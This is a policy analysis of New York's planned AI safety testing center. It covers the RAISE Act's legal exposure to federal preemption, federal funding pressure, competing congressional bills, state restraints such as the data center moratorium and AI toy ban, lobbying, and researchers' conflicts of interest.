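### Could Congress preempt a research center?

Federal law preempts state law when it gives people or companies rights or duties that the state law contradicts. The center imposes no duties on anyone, so it creates no such conflict. To stop the center, Congress would have to forbid New York to fund the research, and the Supreme Court has rejected that kind of command. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalizing sports betting, because Congress can regulate people but can't give orders to state legislatures.

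Congress could still restrict the center's work with a law that applied to everyone. Federal rules on dangerous pathogens already apply to public and private university laboratories. A similar law could require a license to test whether a model can help design a virus, or set security standards for anyone holding a company's unreleased model.

The White House could ask companies, without a law, to withhold unreleased models from the center. It made the same request about Britain's institute in September.

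### The constitutional case against the RAISE Act

Congress could override the RAISE Act under its power over interstate commerce. Even if Congress doesn't act, opponents can argue that the act is unconstitutional.

Courts treat the commerce clause as a limit on the states even where Congress has not acted. In National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. As Bullock reads the decision, a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favors local businesses over out-of-state ones. Opponents of state AI laws prefer Pike v. Bruce Church (1970), under which even a neutral law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that proposals like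 the RAISE Act are unlikely to bring substantial safety benefits. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment that New York's legislators did not share.

Bullock is probably right about how a court would rule, but the Pike test is still good law, since six of the nine justices in Ross wanted to keep it. Applying it to the RAISE Act would be very difficult. Suppose ten developers each spend $2 million a year on compliance. The act would be worth that $20 million if it cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 5,000. No judge can tell whether it does, and most would leave the question to legislators.

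The act's exemption for New York universities and Empire AI may be easier to challenge, because it appears to favor local institutions over a university in New Jersey, for example. The state could answer that academic researchers don't compete with OpenAI. If the state lost, a court could strike down the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force. That might most hurt the center's own researchers at Columbia and Cornell, who may need the exemption for some of their safeguard tests.

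The free speech argument is about compelled disclosure. In 2024 a federal appeals court in California blocked part of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because it thought the law forced them to give opinions on controversial subjects. An AI company could make the same argument about having to describe catastrophic risks that it considers far-fetched. New York would answer that governments have long made sellers disclose facts about dangerous products. That answer is convincing for incident reports but less convincing for a safety framework, which contains judgments about the future.

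In its Colorado suit, xAI argued that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026). Even if a court agreed, that might not invalidate the RAISE Act, which does not tell developers what their models may write.

A company that wanted an emergency order before 1 January would also have to explain why it had waited since March, when Hochul signed the amended RAISE Act. In September a federal judge in Minnesota refused to block a state ban on AI "nudification" tools, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed before suing. xAI has appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

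New York's main defense is its police power, a state's general authority to protect health and safety. Courts often presume that Congress did not mean to override state law in fields that states have traditionally regulated. The federal government could reply that biological weapons and attacks on power grids are matters of national security, which is mainly a federal responsibility. That argument might sway a court interpreting a vague federal statute, but if there is no statute, it is mostly a reason for Congress to pass one.

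### What the center would lose without the act

If a court blocked only the RAISE Act, the largest developers would still have to publish safety frameworks under California's SB 53, and the center could compare its test results with those frameworks. If Congress overrode both laws, the center would have to rely on whatever the companies chose to publish or were required to publish under a new federal rule.

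In either case, DIGIT would no longer have incident reports or risk summaries to share with the center, or developers' fees that might pay for tests. The attorney general could not use the center's findings to sue a company under the act. The center would lose some influence but little of its ability to do research. It would keep its gifts, its SUNY capital and its access to Empire AI, and could go on testing public products and open-weight models.

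### Pressure through federal grants

The broadband threat is unlikely to make New York give in. About $21 billion is at stake nationally, but New York's entire allocation under the program was about $665 million, or roughly 0.3% of one year's state budget. Bullock quotes two commentators who thought rich states like New York could afford to do without the money.

It is also unclear whether the administration could legally withhold the money. According to Lawfare, the order rests on the theory that officials may consider a state's AI policy when deciding whether its plans for the money serve the public interest. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island rejected a similar attempt to make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But the broadband law makes officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge, so Bullock does not predict who would win.

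Research grants give the federal government more leverage over the center. None of the center's announced money is federal, but the universities where its researchers work rely heavily on federal grants. An agency might treat a grant to Binghamton, a state university, as a grant to New York and attach the order's conditions to it. Those conditions would not obviously apply to Columbia and Cornell, which are private, but the administration has found other grounds for cutting their federal funding.

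In March 2025 the federal government canceled about $400 million in grants and contracts at Columbia over the university's response to antisemitism. Columbia agreed that July to pay more than $220 million and got most of its grants back. In November 2025 Cornell made a $60 million deal to recover about $250 million. Neither dispute was about AI, but Columbia's canceled grants were worth about seven times the center's announced budget. Wing, one of the center's two directors, was Columbia's head of research at the time and still is, so she is also responsible for grants that an unwelcome report could endanger.

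A university could sue. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by cutting Harvard's research money. But laboratories have to pay their staff while a case goes on, and a private warning is much harder to challenge than a formal cancellation. The center would be safer with permanent directors who have no other university to protect, and with testers whose salaries come entirely from gifts or state money.

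### Three bills in Congress

Earlier federal proposals were a bigger threat to New York's law. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft, could have preempted three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. The draft was stricter than the RAISE Act in one useful way, because an event could count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

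In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan turned part of the draft into a bill, which Obernolte's office announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. That could have stopped New York from adding state-licensed audits to the RAISE Act.

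Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, and there are now two other bills like it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main federal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
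| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Independent verification organizations | Could block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organizations | Would have to approve advanced models before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could enforce safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

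The SAFE AI Act would do the most to make a state tester redundant. Federal evaluators would test models before companies used them even internally, and they would have a right of access that New York can't match. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of the federal program wouldn't start until mid-2028. The center could then concentrate on products already on sale and on publishing its results, which CAISI has stopped doing. New York's members of Congress should ask for a clause that lets federal evaluators share tests and findings with state laboratories.

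The other two bills could give the center a formal role. If their rules allowed a public university to become a verification organization, the center could apply and get the access to unreleased models that it now has to request as a favor. But it could not credibly verify a company's model and also critique that verification as an outsider. It might do more good by spot-checking the private verifiers, as it could with state-licensed auditors.

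None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up federal oversight of safety testing while letting states continue to oversee the industry, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026). Preemption could easily return in the bargaining, because it is the obvious demand for Republicans to make in exchange for their votes.

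## Can New York both restrain the AI industry and profit from it?

New York can probably do both, but so far it has been strictest where it had the least to lose. Hell Gate asked the question in a headline the day after the center's launch and wrote of the state's "uneasy honeytrap dynamic". The article begins with Governor Hochul's mission to "rein in artificial intelligence", then reports that the center will run on the state's own AI computing project, with a gift from the chair of that project's board.

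A state can tax an industry and regulate it without contradiction, as New York has long done with banks. But people have a conflict of interest when they must both court a company and decide whether to publish bad news about it.

### The restraints

The RAISE Act is one of several restraints. In July, Hochul paused state environmental permits for up to a year for new data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to SiliconANGLE's *New York becomes first US state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the halted development at $10 billion. Legislators had passed their own one-year moratorium in June, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

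Hochul paused new hyperscale data centers to protect the power grid, the environment and people's electricity bills, and she also wants better terms from developers. The pause has little to do with AI safety. In her press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, she promises towns a formula for setting their opening request when they negotiate payments from a data center. She also says the state will consider requiring data centers to pay into a grid fund. The state will lift the moratorium once its standards are ready, so data centers will be able to come to New York, but at a higher price.

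The newest restraints protect children. On 28 October, Hochul signed a law that bans chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" with anyone under 18. The attorney general can sue violators from 1 January, and the penalties could include shutting down the chatbot, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). On 24 November, she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots for children aged 12 and under. *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that some toys tested by a consumer group had discussed sex or told children where to look for matches at home. The ban starts in late February, after the holidays. *Hochul signs five-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* (2026) reports fines of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

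New York treats frontier developers more leniently. One that fails to register under the RAISE Act faces a fine of $1,000 a day. The act doesn't let the state take a model off the market for helping people build weapons, though the state may be able to shut down a chatbot that manipulates teenagers.

Some of this difference is justified, because the harm to children is easier to demonstrate and a ban on talking toys is easy to write. But losing those toys would also barely affect the state's economy, while any governor would like to attract the frontier developers.

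Hochul says she will go further in January, when, according to Hughes, her State of the State address will propose putting independent experts inside AI companies to make sure they follow the rules, and will insist that humans remain in control of the technology. *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* (Clark, 2026) reports that legislators' proposals include the TERMINATOR Act, a bill that would build on the RAISE Act. Requiring companies to accept independent experts would be a big change, since companies now choose which outsiders to admit. If the center supplied the experts, its conflicts of interest would matter much more.

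These plans are more than campaign talk. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported that Hochul made reining in Big Tech a main part of her reelection campaign. But she launched the center a week after the election and signed the toy ban two weeks after that.

### What New York hopes to gain

When Hochul proposed Empire AI in January 2024, she said, "Whoever dominates the AI industry will dominate the next era of human history." Creating jobs was one of the project's original aims. Companies in the state attracted more than $10 billion in AI venture capital in 2025, second only to California, and the New York City area has more than 45,000 AI workers, according to Pena's (2026) *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions*, given on behalf of the Partnership for New York City, a business group.

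The state has committed far more money to building things than to testing them, as the table shows. The table also includes one subsidy that a developer had requested but not received when the moratorium began.

| Project | State money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Micron's planned factories near Syracuse | Up to $5.5 billion over 20 years | Memory chips, many of them for AI servers |
| Stream's proposed data center in western New York | $716 million in state sales tax exemptions, requested | Commercial computing |
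| Empire AI | Up to $340 million in capital | Computing for university research |
| The center | $25 million in SUNY capital, plus operating support of unknown size | AI research and testing |

Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers* (2026) reports that Stream wanted another $716 million in local sales tax exemptions for the $19 billion project. At a 4% tax rate, the state's share of the exemption implies about $17.9 billion in untaxed purchases, or 94% of the project's cost.

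Hochul wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for massive data centers. If she succeeds, the state will both restrain the industry and collect more from each center that still gets built, although some developers may choose another state. Business groups warned that her moratorium on data centers could hurt New York, while Hochul said the state needed time to write rules (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

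The state's largest financial interest in AI is probably indirect, since an AI slump would reduce its tax revenue even if no AI company had an office in New York. The state comptroller estimates that Wall Street has provided roughly a fifth of the state's tax revenue in recent years. AI companies have driven much of the stock market's growth. Wall Street's bonus pool for 2024 was $47.5 billion. If a fall in AI shares cut that pool by a tenth, and the state taxed bonuses at an effective 6%, the state would lose about $285 million in a year, or five times the center's announced funding. No single test is likely to move the market that much.

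### How lobbying changed the RAISE Act

The history of the RAISE Act is the best evidence that economic interests can weaken the state's restraints. In 2025 a joint letter from trade associations, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, warned that the bill could undermine New York's leadership in technology. Route Fifty's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, also sent legislators a memo against it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state.

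Supporters campaigned too. More than 150 parents signed a letter to Hochul in December 2025, organized by ParentsTogether and the Tech Oversight Project (2025).

Hochul opened the final negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). California's legislators had weakened that law under pressure from AI developers. New York's negotiators won back the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and a new oversight office with broader authority than California's law provides.

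They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have used computing costs instead of revenue to decide which companies were covered. That rule would have covered well-funded start-ups with few sales, and more Chinese developers.

This does not prove that Hochul acted for the lobbyists. Similar laws in two large states are cheaper to follow than different ones, and they weaken the federal complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described her long practice of steering between policies backed by labor unions and those backed by industry. But her opening offer would have given the industry even more than the final law did, and the legislature had to bargain for much of what makes New York's act stronger than California's.

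### Universities and the advertisements

Some of the center's partner universities belonged to the AI Alliance, a group that advertised against the bill. Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article in The Verge, that the group had probably spent $17,000 to $25,000 on the ads, which started on 23 November 2025 and may have reached more than two million people. In the ads, the group said the bill would "stifle job growth" and slow an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York. Its members included Meta, IBM and other technology companies, as well as Cornell and New York University, both founding members of Empire AI. Morrisett, the center's interim co-director, is a dean at Cornell.

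Field established that the universities were members of the organization that ran the ads. The article does not show that they approved the ads, paid for them or knew about them beforehand. The headline says that universities "were part of the push", but Field wrote that they might have joined the campaign inadvertently. The Verge asked nine universities and engineering schools about the campaign. Only Northeastern responded, and it did not comment before publication.

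The universities may still have had a legitimate interest in the bill. The AI Alliance (2025) sent its own letter to legislative leaders on behalf of the open-source AI community. According to its summary of the letter, the Alliance argued that the bill would make developers liable for uses they could not control and effectively block the release of the most capable open-weight models in New York. The center will depend heavily on such models. The objection had some force against the original ban on unsafe releases, but it has much less against the final act, which has no such ban.

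Cornell should say whether it supported the campaign. If it did not, it should make sure a group it belongs to can't use its name to oppose a law that Cornell researchers may help the state apply.

### The donor, the universities and the next employer

Secunda's two roles conflict mainly over Empire AI. The center needs time on Empire AI's machines, and it will have to judge whether they are secure enough to hold a company's unreleased model. A researcher who thinks they aren't will have to tell Empire AI, whose chair is also the center's largest donor.

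Secunda's link to Bloomberg matters less. The company uses AI in its products and announced its own language model in 2023, but training that model took only about 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or about a four-hundredth of the RAISE Act's threshold. Secunda also appears to want the tests, saying in SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) that independent testing would help researchers understand what powerful systems can do. Private gifts also let the center refuse money from the companies it tests.

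The center should publish the gift agreement, so that anyone can check whether donors have a say in what it studies or publishes. It should also name the other donors, because the public can't look for their conflicts of interest, as it can for Secunda's, without knowing who they are.

University researchers have more varied ties, some of them indirect. In 2020, Amazon promised Columbia $5 million over five years for an AI research center. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, the maker of Claude, so a Columbia professor with an Amazon grant would have an indirect tie to Anthropic. A disclosure form that covered only money from Anthropic would miss it. Wing used to run Microsoft's basic research laboratories, and Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI. Her former job belongs in a public register of interests, although it ended years ago and is no evidence of bias.

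The center cannot simply exclude everyone who has ever taken a company's money. Suppose that 10% of its 80 researchers have a tie to a given company. If the center picks five testers at random, the chance that at least one has a tie is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

But 72 researchers have no tie to that company, so the center has many possible replacements if it knows about the ties before it chooses the team. A large network has this advantage over a small institute, although only a few of the 72 may have the right skills.

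Future jobs are harder to police than past grants. A postdoc may test a company's model in the spring and apply to work there in the fall. For two years after state employees leave, New York's ethics law generally bars them from being paid to appear before their old agency. The law covers Binghamton's staff, who are state employees, but not Columbia's or Cornell's. It also would not stop a tester from joining the company the day after leaving the university.

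Banning testers from joining a company for a year or two after testing its models would better protect the center's reputation, but it would drive away many of the young specialists the center needs. A more practical rule would require testers to report any job discussions with a company immediately and withdraw from tests of its models. Someone with no plans to leave, such as a tenured professor, should also review each report before publication.

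### Too little, too much, or the wrong order?

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez thinks the state does too little to regulate AI. In *New York still needs more AI regulation*, Gonzalez (2026) wrote in October that it was up to Hochul to sign the bills on chatbots and data centers that the legislature had passed. Clark reported in September that the state comptroller's auditors had found AI governance lacking at both SUNY and the New York City government. That is embarrassing for SUNY, which is about to judge how well companies manage AI, but it has no bearing on whether Binghamton's scientists can test a model.

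Some of the industry's arguments are stronger than others. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that state laws like the RAISE Act would help China win the AI race, according to Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. It is hard to see how publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents would do that. The complaint about start-ups was stronger when computing cost determined which companies the bill covered.

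Pena made a stronger objection in testimony on the NY AI Act, a separate bill on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring. The bill would require outside audits but does not say what a company must do to pass one. The same problem could undermine the state-licensed audits in the proposed second version of the RAISE Act. The center could address this by developing and publishing standards before the legislature makes audits compulsory.

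One could also reasonably argue that New York can oversee AI well only if it has its own AI industry. People who have built these systems know where to look for faults, and they are easier to recruit if they already live nearby. Gilman, for example, came to DIGIT from an AI security company. *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, an op-ed in amNewYork, instead used the state's strength in AI to argue against the act, praising Empire AI.

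The argument is convincing about experts and computers but much less so about subsidies. Testers need skilled engineers and somewhere to run models, and Empire AI helps with both. They don't need a chip factory or a $19 billion data center. A large local industry can make oversight harder, because each company can threaten to take its jobs elsewhere.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the classic example of a government body that both promoted and regulated an industry. In 1954 Congress told it to encourage civilian nuclear power and to license reactors and keep them safe. In 1957 the AEC published a study that estimated up to 3,400 deaths from a severe reactor accident. When scientists updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for larger reactors, they estimated up to 45,000. The AEC did not release the update until 1973, after critics demanded it under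 the Freedom of Information Act. The next year Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

New York has divided the work better than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did. Empire AI provides the computers, the center is supposed to test models, and the attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor, enforces most of the RAISE Act. The AEC also controlled much of the secret information about nuclear technology and paid for much of the research, so few outsiders could repeat its studies. Outside researchers can repeat many AI tests, at least on open-weight models.

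But much of New York's system still depends on the governor, who proposes the budget, appoints most of SUNY's trustees and chooses the head of the department that contains the AI oversight office. The governor also negotiates with companies over subsidies and data centers. A director waiting for the state to pay for a permanent building might delay a report until after the budget passed, even if nobody in Albany had ordered the center to hide it.

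Separating the agencies may not be enough either. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. The 1965 study stayed secret because its authors could not release it without the AEC. That is a good reason for the center to settle its publication rule before its researchers find something that the state, a donor or a company would prefer to keep quiet.
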